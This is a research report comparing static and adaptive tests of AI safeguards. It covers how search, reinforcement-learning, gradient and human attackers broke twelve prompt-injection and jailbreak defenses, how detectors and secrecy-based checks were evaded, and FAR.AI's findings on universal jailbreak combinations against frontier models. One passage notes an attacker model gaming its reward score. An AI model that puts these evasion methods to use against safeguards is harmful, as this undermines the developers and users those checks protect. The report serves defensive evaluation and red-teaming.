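The fourth study, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), took the opposite approach by combining four attacks into a package, AutoAttack, that runs with the same settings on every classifier. AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds (union coverage). The procedure is fixed, but the attacks search for new alterations against each classifier, so AutoAttack is very different from a list of ready-made inputs.

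They ran it on 49 classifiers that involve no randomness, from recent papers. In all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower in 13 cases, and more than 30 points lower in eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with a far more expensive attack. Among 25 classifiers tested on the same photographs with the same limit on changes, the order changed too:

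| Classifier | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reported figure | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Second highest | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Third highest (adversarial training with extra data) | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training in its 2018 form | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The two defenses that had looked best ended up behind the 2018 method, which had looked about 20 points worse. Weak tests overstate some defenses far more than others, so they can't be trusted to rank them. The scores in the bottom two rows fell by only three points each. Those classifiers had real robustness, and the original tests had measured it fairly well.

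One reason to combine attacks is that a single attack can fail badly without warning. In the study, one of the four attacks left one classifier's accuracy at 89.5% while another reduced it to zero, so a tester who had run only the first would have thought the classifier highly robust.

Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, yet AutoAttack would have corrected nearly every published figure without being adapted to each defense. These positions are compatible because Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack. A defense that fails it is weak, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. In one case, a mathematical proof shows how close AutoAttack came to the true worst case. The proof guarantees that no alteration within the limit can push the accuracy of the most robust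 classifier on the MNIST digits below 93.32%, and AutoAttack pushed it down to 93.96%. Such proofs were not yet competitive for harder images with larger changes.

### Why language models have no equivalent

Automatic attacks work well on images. An attacker can adjust pixel values by tiny amounts, so the gradient is a good guide. The limit on changes defines exactly which attacks are allowed, and a program can tell whether the label is wrong. AutoAttack needs only runs of 100 gradient steps, plus one run of 5,000 queries that uses no gradient, and Croce and Hein estimate that it takes about as much computation as the original tests did on average.

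Text has none of these advantages. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker has to swap whole words or word fragments, and that a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. Gradient methods for text are still unreliable. The best-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 word fragments. There is also no agreed limit on what an attacker may write, so testers can't say precisely which attacks they have covered. Testers also rely on a judge to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, and an automated search can fool the judge without getting real help from the model. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

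Skilled people still routinely find attacks on language models that automated methods miss, as they do in ordinary computer security. For image classifiers, people instead wrote programs that searched better than any person could. A language-model developer who wants a figure comparable to AutoAttack's therefore has to pay for expert time or a large search. The cheap alternative is a list of old prompts or a generic search with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues judge that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. In 2025, their own attacks fully or substantially broke all twelve defenses they re-tested.

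### When a static result is informative

A static result is most useful when the attack succeeds. If a listed attack gets past a safeguard on 40% of harmful requests, an adaptive attacker can use the same attack and do at least as well, so 40% is a minimum for the worst case. Carlini and Wagner use this reasoning to order their tests, starting with an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, because a detector that fails against that attacker will also fail against better-informed ones. It therefore makes sense to run a fixed list first, since doing so takes little effort and can spare the testers from designing new attacks.

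One real success refutes the claim that nothing gets through a safeguard. Refuting the claim that at most 5% of requests get through takes a rate clearly above 5%, measured by a judge with few false alarms. A failed attack does much less to support either claim, because it shows only that this attack, in this form, didn't work on this version of the safeguard.

Low static rates can still be informative if most real attackers reuse public methods. Suppose that 99% of attempts on a product copy known attacks, which succeed 1% of the time, and the other 1% come from skilled people who succeed 90% of the time. The overall rate is

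0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.9%

which is close to the static figure of 1%. A developer who wants to know how many attempts will succeed next week could reasonably use the list, provided that it reflects what people are currently trying. Nasr and colleagues concede something similar about detectors, which they say can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks" and so remain useful as one part of a larger defense. That is a practical judgment, though, and not a measurement of how many real attackers are unsophisticated.

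The calculation also assumes that the skilled attackers don't share their methods. If one of them publishes a working attack and half of the copiers switch to it, the overall rate rises to about 46%. The static figure stays at 1% until someone adds the new attack to the list.

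## What happened when defenses with near-zero reported rates met adaptive attackers?

Research on image classifiers had shown by 2020 that a defense can stop every published attack and still fail once someone designs an attack specifically for it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of whether 12 recent defenses for language models had the same weakness. For each defense, they picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and let it adapt to what the defense did. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% against most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

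The 14 researchers on the paper by Nasr and colleagues include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer-security conference, lists the paper for 2026. This report quotes its rates from the October 2025 version.

### The twelve defenses

Three of the defenses change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on that request. RPO adds a fixed instruction that its developers optimised against earlier jailbreak attacks.

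Three more defenses train the model itself on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign do it for prompt injections.

Four of the defenses are detectors, which are filters placed before or after the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product.

The remaining two defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a second model the suspect text and a secret key, with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text, on the assumption that the model followed it instead. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. An action that the agent takes both times can't have come from the user's request, so MELON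 attributes it to an injection.

### The four kinds of attacker

Every attacker in the study works in a loop. It proposes attack texts, scores them, keeps the promising ones and uses those to write the next batch.

Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose which words to swap. Nasr and colleagues ran one, GCG, and used it only against RPO.

The reinforcement-learning attack uses a language model without safety training. The model writes an attack, receives the target's response and a score, and revises the attack for five rounds. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 such sessions for each test case and updated the model to favour attacks that had scored well. Against Data Sentinel, the model did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that worked fully.

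The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. At each step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of them, with their results, and writes eight new ones. Another model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not guide the search until an attempt had succeeded. The attack could send at most 800 queries per case.

The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote texts for an AI agent to come across, watched its reasoning and tool use, and tried again. Shorter successful texts scored higher, so people had a reason to keep improving an attack after it worked.

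These attackers had different levels of access. The gradient attack needs full access to the model's internals. The reinforcement-learning attack mostly used the probabilities that the model gave to the attacker's preferred answer. The search attack used the target's output and, when facing a detector, also the detector's decision and confidence score. The competitors saw what the agent did, but not which model it ran on or whether there was a defense. No attacker had an artificially low computing budget.

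Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace environments, leaving out the banking environment because they thought it less realistic. They tested the two jailbreak defenses on HarmBench. They checked successes by hand because an attack could score highly without exposing a weakness in the defense. Against StruQ, for example, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploits the tendency of language models to echo repeated text.

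### Rates before and after

The table gives each defense's ASR under static and adaptive attacks. Except where noted, Nasr and colleagues measured the static figure with AgentDojo's standard attack text. They tested the three defenses marked with a dash on other benchmarks.

| Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive attack | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (on Meta SecAlign 70B) | 1% | Search | 99% |
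| Prompt Sandwiching (on Meta SecAlign 70B) | 4% | Search | 99% |
| RPO | – | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | – | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | – | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 2% as reported, 5% as re-measured | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI (on Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 15% | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard (on Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 26% | Search | 94% |
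| Model Armor (on Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 28% | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard (on Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Near-zero share of missed attacks, as reported | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON (on Llama 3.3 70B) | 23% | Search | 76% without knowledge of the defense, 95% with it |

The last column mixes different measures. Most rows show the share of cases in which the attacker got the agent to do what they wanted. The Data Sentinel row shows how accurately the hijacked model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. A model with no defense was about as accurate on the attacker's task.

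Spotlighting's 1% attack success rate depends heavily on the underlying model. Meta SecAlign 70B is already trained to resist injections, and the static attack succeeded against it in only 5% of cases without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lacks that training, the same attack succeeded in 30% of cases with no defense and 28% with Spotlighting. The 1% is therefore not a property of Spotlighting alone, even for the static attack.

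Three of the detectors also didn't start near zero in this test. With Protect AI, PromptGuard or Model Armor in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard attack still succeeded in 15% to 28% of cases, and two of the three detectors had barely reduced its success rate. PIGuard and MELON both stopped the standard attack completely on Gemini. MELON also stopped it on two of the other three models, but not on Llama.

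Against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the static test was useless for comparing defenses. The standard attack had an ASR of 0% with every defense and also with none. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. Here is how far each defense lowered the search attack's rate, and how many of the user's tasks the agent could still complete:

| Defense | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, GPT-5 Mini |
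|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

PIGuard lowered the ASR by more than 25 points on both models, but with it the agent running on Gemini completed only about half as many of the user's tasks. Nasr and colleagues write that all four detectors substantially reduce usefulness. Their figures support this for three of them, but with PromptGuard the agent completed about as many tasks as without a defense. PromptGuard also did almost nothing against the search attack. Protect AI blanks out some of the secrets that an attacker might want to steal, and Nasr and colleagues dropped the attacker goals that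 this made impossible. This partly explains its 81% ASR, which is higher than the rate with no defense.

The most favourable result is Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, which cut the ASR from 75% to 47% without making the model less useful to the user. But Spotlighting had an ASR of 99% on each of the other three models, and results can vary a lot between search runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, for example several searches in parallel, would also break GPT-5 Mini. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

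The attacks exploited a different weakness in each group of defenses. The prompting defenses emphasized the user's task, which didn't help when the attacker presented the malicious action as part of that task. The training-based defenses had learned from attacks fixed in advance, and failed in the same way as the image classifiers trained on weak attacks. The detectors missed texts that looked like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch those would also block many harmless texts.

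MELON is the clearest test of a defense that depends on secrecy. Even with no information about how MELON worked, the search program succeeded in 76% of cases, because some of its texts happened to trigger the malicious action only in the run with the real user request. When Nasr and colleagues gave the program a full description of MELON, it quickly began producing texts that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the attack success rate by about 19 percentage points.

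### People against the search program

The competition and the search program shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, attacker goal, model and defense. The search program succeeded in 69% of them. In every scenario, at least one competitor succeeded.

This comparison favours the people, because their 100% counts every scenario that at least one of hundreds of competitors broke, while the program's rate comes from a single run. Three competitors tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. Unlike the program, they also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. Still, the program found no successful attack on nearly a third of the scenarios, and the competitors broke all of those, so a developer who had relied on the program alone would have wrongly counted them as safe.

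The competition also produced average success rates, but they are misleading. In the scenario for MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning and no defense, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON, yet competitors submitted 69 successful injections against MELON in all. In the scenario for PromptGuard, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense, and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. It is much more likely that different people, or the same people with more practice, attacked the two versions than that the detector helped the attackers. The submissions came from experts, beginners and people who sent many texts at random, and Nasr and colleagues warn that averaging over such a mixed group can make a defense look better than it is.

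One set of results in their records appears to contradict the paper's statement that competitors beat every challenge. In the Protect AI scenario, two settings of GPT-5 show a 0.0% attack success rate both with and without the detector. The two claims probably use different criteria. The competition's scoring counted an attack only if the agent also completed the user's task, while the main results count any attack that achieved the attacker's goal. Rounding may also hide a few successes among thousands of attempts.

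### Does the result depend on an unusually strong attacker?

Ma and colleagues call the study a valuable worst-case stress test, but object that its attacker is "largely theoretical". They describe this attacker as having access to the model's internals and full knowledge of the defense, and as far stronger than one who can only send queries to a deployed agent. They want to know when an attacker with few resources can succeed.

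Their description fits only part of the study. Among the attacks on the 12 defenses, only the gradient attack on RPO needed access to the model's internals, and the reinforcement-learning attack did slightly better against RPO without it. The search program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. When it succeeded, its first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. The competitors knew nothing about the defenses.

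The objection is stronger for feedback. Someone who plants an injection in a web page usually can't see the victim's agent reasoning about it, and certainly can't see a detector's confidence score. They would have to practise on their own copy of the system and hope that the result carries over. The static rate also comes from one standard text, while the adaptive search could send up to 800 queries, so some of the gap between 1% and 99% must come from the extra tries rather than from adaptation. This doesn't matter for a worst-case figure, because real attackers can also try many times.

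Other teams with different attackers have found the same pattern, usually with a smaller gap. Six months before the study appeared, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. They concluded that anyone designing a defense should test it with adaptive attacks.

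*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to what Ma and colleagues ask for. Its attackers see only whether an injection worked against the deployed defense, then revise it. The researchers took the highest static and highest adaptive attack success rate (ASR) for each defense, and averaged each set across the defenses. The average ASR rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but by only 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, the defenses that had done best against static attacks. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% to 96% against the same three.

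The paper proposes its own defense, so its researchers had an incentive to show that older defenses fail badly, yet they found much lower attack success rates. The two studies used different models, tasks and attackers, so the lower rates don't refute the higher ones. But they do suggest that a strong search achieves 90%, while a lighter one may get through about half the time. Either rate is too high for a defense that protects a bank account.

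*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees each response and can change its approach, while the defender treats every round as a new conversation. Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of runs, depending on the defender, and within 15 rounds in 8.3% to 19.0%.

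This result needs a correction for repetition too. If an attack had a 1% chance in every round and learned nothing, it would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time:

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14%

That is in the middle of the range that Jain and colleagues found. A defender with a first-round rate of 1% could therefore reach 14% by the end even if the attackers didn't adapt, but a defender with a rate much closer to 0% could not. Measuring how much the attackers learned would require a comparison with 15 independent attempts. Either way, a safeguard developer who tests only one round will miss most of the successes.

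Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, and that most of those attacks had little resemblance to the ones in existing benchmarks. Here too, similar averages concealed large differences within scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the attackers succeeded against Opus in 60% of runs and against GPT-5.4 in only 7%. The 945 published transcripts work out at 15 runs per scenario and defender, so those two rates represent nine successes and one success. The gap is large, but the exact percentages are rough, with confidence intervals of 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%. The ranking of the defenders also changed from scenario to scenario, with agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that every scenario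 ranks the defenders identically.

Results like these also depend on the judge. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk on attacker-defender competitions, Jain warned that keyword matching and basic grading by a language model frequently mistake safe refusals for successful attacks, an error that can add up over 15 rounds.

The gap also appears with agents that run on commercial models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, while the adapted ones succeeded on 31% to 95%.

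### From prompt injection to misuse

Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, in which the attacker wants an agent to take a particular action. Of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. Anyone who cites "12 out of 12" as evidence about safeguards against weapons misuse is relying mostly on tests in which an agent took an unwanted action, such as sending an email.

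There are reasons to expect the result to carry over. Both jailbreak defenses failed at least as badly as the others, with attack success rates of 96% to 100%. Adaptive attacks also suit jailbreaks better than prompt injections, because a user who asks for harmful help can see the model's answer and adjust the next attempt, while someone attacking through a web page usually can't.

These attack success rates may also overstate the risk in practice. Code can check whether a prompt injection succeeded, because it has a clear end point, such as a sent email. HarmBench's judge instead counts any clear attempt to help as a success, so an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers shows that the defense no longer makes the model refuse, but not that the answers would help anyone build a weapon. Nasr and colleagues also evaluated each defense separately. A developer's product may combine refusal training,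 input and output filters, and account monitoring, and someone who sends hundreds of failed harmful requests may lose access before one succeeds.

The study offers some evidence about combining defenses, because it also tested the external defenses on Meta SecAlign 70B, a model already trained to resist injections. With the PIGuard detector in place, the search attack succeeded in 64% of cases on that model and 61% on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B it was built from. The extra training added no measurable protection beyond the detector's, at least against this attack. But we can't infer much from two weak layers of defense against injections about how well several strong layers would work against misuse.

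Derya and Sunar's re-test of JBShield, a jailbreak defense, shows how a test can look adaptive without being strong. JBShield checks the model's internal state for two signals, one that the request is harmful and one that it is a jailbreak, and blocks the request only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers had tested it against versions of GCG that tried to weaken the harmfulness signal while strengthening the jailbreak signal, and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

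The obvious modifications of GCG didn't get past JBShield reliably, so Derya and Sunar used what they learned from each failed version to design the next. JBShield detects an attack only when the harmfulness and jailbreak signals are both high, and the final version avoided detection by pushing only the harmfulness signal below its threshold. Its ASR averaged 46.2% across five configurations, with a maximum of 53.4%. JBShield also has a second component that tries to weaken attacks, and the ASR against the complete system was up to 30.7%. Recalibrating JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples didn't stop the attack, so Derya and Sunar blame the design rather than the settings.

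These rates are about half of those that Nasr and colleagues reached against Circuit Breakers and RPO. They also come from one small model, and the attacker needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services don't have. The rates show that the published 0% was wrong as a worst case, but not that an ordinary user could get past JBShield half the time.

Derya and Sunar cite a separate result on Circuit Breakers that supports the 100% attack success rate in the larger study. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack that the defense's developers had used in their own evaluation, and also reached 100% on both models released with the defense. Their attack directly alters the numerical representation of the input, so it works only for someone who has a copy of the model, whereas the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues produces ordinary text.

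### Defenses that held

Nasr and colleagues chose not to test one family of defenses, which includes CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard. In these, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so text in an email can't add a new action to the plan. They explain that an attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful, since an agent often can't know what to do until it has read the email. A fair test would need scenarios in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

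The study shows that two ways of making a model resist bad instructions (prompting and training) and two ways of detecting them (separate classifiers and checks that rely on a secret) all failed against its attacks. It can't show that every approach fails, because the 12 defenses include none that the researchers expected to withstand their attacks by design.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defenses that check an agent's actions from outside the model, among them CaMeL and Progent, an open-source program that enforces a policy on what the agent may do. The defenses would run on AgentDojo against an attacker who knows the policy and could try, for example, to disguise where a piece of text came from or persuade the user to approve a bad action. If the ASR stayed near zero, the researchers would take that as evidence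 that these defenses are stronger than the older kind. If not, the field would be repeating its earlier mistake. They regard the question as still open.

A simpler check outside the model has survived a long attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defense configurations against a program that made more than 20,000 attacks, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The program tried to make a model reveal secrets that researchers had placed in it. The program eventually got past all the configurations that left the model to guard its own secrets. It never got past a filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

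That is good evidence for a narrow kind of protection. The developer in this test knows in advance exactly which secrets must not appear, so ordinary code can search for them. Nobody can list every answer that would help someone make a chemical weapon, so a filter for that purpose has to be another model that classifies text by its meaning, with the same weaknesses as the detectors in the larger study.

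Derya and Sunar also propose a defense that tracks how the model's tendency to refuse develops across many layers, rather than checking two signals at fixed points. It flags patterns unlike those of ordinary harmless or harmful requests. They attacked it themselves with full knowledge of the design, and their best attack had an ASR of only 7% and took 13 times as much computation. JBShield's developers also initially got a 0% result against their own modified attacks, so the 7% needs confirmation from another team.

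### Is the standard fair to defenses?

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field penalizes researchers for gaps in their defenses but not for gaps in their attacks. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defense has to work across many models, data sets and attacker adaptations without making the system slower or less useful.

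The complaint about how researchers earn credit is fair, and it applies to some readings of the study. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense, used different benchmarks for different groups, and state that the rates may not be comparable across defenses. Ranking the 12 defenses by adaptive ASR, or concluding from the table that Circuit Breakers is worse than PIGuard, therefore misuses the data. Choosing the attack to suit the defense is still a sound way to test whether it holds up against a determined attacker, who would make the same choice. The unequal burden comes from what developers claim for their defenses, and they can reduce it by claiming less.

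*RAISED* (2026), which presents a new way of making agents more robust to injections, makes a smaller claim by limiting its results to static injections. Its developers also ran PISmith, a published tool that optimises injections against a particular model, but in most combinations of model and defense the tool never got any signal of progress to optimise on. They could have reported this as a near-zero adaptive rate, but they left the runs out of their robustness results on the ground that a failed optimisation isn't evidence of robustness, and called robustness to adaptive attacks an open question.

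Stronger attacks wouldn't reveal every error in a defense's reported rate, though. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a filter scored on the refusals it adds. The researchers kept the attack, harmful requests, guardrail and judge the same and changed only the text they fed into one of the guardrail's internal inputs. Depending on that text, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none. An adaptive attacker would not have found this error, because it came from what the testers let the defense read during scoring.

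## Do the safeguards on commercial frontier models show the same gap?

The 2025 re-tests mostly examined research defenses, one at a time. Companies that sell frontier models usually combine several safeguards, and an attacker has to get past all of them at once, so the combination might work even if each safeguard would fail alone.

The evidence is mixed. In July 2026, a cheap, fixed set of attacks broke the safeguards of two of four leading models, but none of the attacks worked reliably on the other two. Those attacks weren't adapted to their targets, whereas AISI's red teamers adapt theirs and had broken every system they had tested by December 2025.

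### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The fixed set of attacks comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit that launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The researchers adapted most of the techniques because developers tend to block well-known prompts.

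Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations of the techniques. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer chose the other 500. The red teamer favored techniques that tend to work in practice, but did not tune the combinations to any particular model.

The 360 harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical content that is harmful whatever the reason for asking. Two outside experts rated each of these. The other half are less technical and have an obviously harmful purpose.

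Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each one had to pass two smaller tests first. It went forward in a domain if it succeeded on at least half of eight requests, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The last test used all 72. A combination that succeeded on 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Here are the numbers that were universal in at least one domain:

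| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert's pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the effect of expertise. The share of combinations that were universal rose from 6.3% in the random pool to 77% in the expert's on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models show a clear gap between average and worst case. On each, more than nine in ten random combinations were not universal, but anyone who kept the best one had a method for most requests in a domain.

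The expert mostly exploited the same weak points, but with a higher success rate. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the average success rates of the two pools had a rank correlation of 0.93.

### Do the layers explain the difference?

The results for biology suggest that layered safeguards help. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models. The expert's combinations produced none on Grok 4.5 either, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. That claim is inconsistent with the technical report's result for biology.

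As a baseline, Timm and colleagues sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. The companies' services rejected many of these before the model generated anything. Anthropic's service rejected every request sent to Claude Fable 5. The other three services rejected between 81% and 100% of the biological requests. Outside biology, Gemini's service rejected at most 3%, and Grok's rejected 39% of the chemical requests but no more than 8% in any other group.

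So Grok and Gemini resisted the random search in the one domain where their developers had a strong filter in front of the model. But a filter that blocks plain requests doesn't necessarily block disguised ones. Filters also can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's service rejected few chemical or explosives requests for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no combination was universal in those domains either.

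Timm and colleagues think the two robust models benefit from more than a year of work on layered defenses, and they recommend the same approach to other developers. Without such layers, a model that looks safe can fail almost completely under attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download. The model refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak. Three simple attacks, which took between 15 and 150 minutes of effort, succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged.

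### What "none found" covers

Timm and colleagues left out dynamic methods, their term for attacks that adapt to the live model. They explain that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but cost too much to run across thousands of combinations and hundreds of requests. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they therefore searched only a static pool of attacks and found nothing. This result isn't an adaptive worst case, and they don't present it as one.

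Even for the static pool, the search covered very little of the space of 100 million combinations. A random draw of 1,000 with no success can't confidently rule out a success rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working combinations. This calculation is rough because the draw was not perfectly uniform, with each of the 23 request-carrying techniques given an equal share. The expert's 500 failures add evidence only about the kinds of combination that this expert expected to work.

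The 75% threshold also hides smaller failures. A combination that succeeded on 70% of the requests in every domain would count as zero universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI says in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that the two strong models "did not fail once". This overstates the results, because in the baseline test without jailbreaks, the judge recorded harmful help from GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the 360 requests. It recorded harmful help from Grok 4.5 on 15.

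The judge consists of three automatic graders, and an answer counts as a success only if it passes all three. When people labeled 600 answers, they found that the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology it missed a third. If those rates applied to every attack, one that succeeded on all requests would score only about 76%, and an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% bar:

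0.764 × 98% + 0.023 × 2% ≈ 75%

The real requirement must be looser, because hundreds of combinations passed, and the judge probably recognises successful answers to a strong jailbreak more easily than those in a mixed sample. But nearly all the judge's mistakes are missed successes, so the counts in the table are more likely too low than too high. The miss rate for the strong models is unknown, because the labelers found no real successes among the sample's 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

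FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues graded them for relevance and for specific, usable content, and cite research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce answer quality less in more capable models.

### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the amount they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. They therefore spent a total of roughly $3,700 on the search against Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and $5,000 on the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278).

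This method would require dividing by zero for the two models with no finds, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical bound instead. If a search finds nothing, one can be 95% confident that a search of that size would find no more than about three on average, since −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. Replacing zero with three gives a minimum cost of about $14,200.

The same $14,200 figure appears for all 12 pairs of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched, so a longer search that also found nothing would raise it without any change to the safeguards. It also applies only to attackers who use random search, and one who adapts might spend less.

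An average per find can mislead in another way, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 finds may be minor variations on a few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also modeled an attacker who works through the combinations in random order and stops at the first universal one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and runs the rest on 103 requests to confirm that they reach a 75% success rate. The model also adjusts for near-duplicates, which make a working combination harder to find. The comparison is the estimated cost for a blind attacker who runs every combination on all 103 requests.

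| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spend per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | no finds |
| Attacker who screens first (by domain, without biology) | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | above $14,200 |
| Blind attacker (by domain, without biology) | $719–$954 | $1,900–$6,200 | above $14,200 |

The models rank in the same order under all three estimates and in every other setting that Timm and colleagues tried. The size of the gap is much less certain. The bound for the strong models is about 245 times the $58 average for Grok 4.5, but only 15 to 20 times what the blind attacker would pay.

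The estimates include only the fees for using the models and leave out the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues describe them as a way to compare models, not as the price an attacker without the toolkit would pay.

### What adaptive experts find

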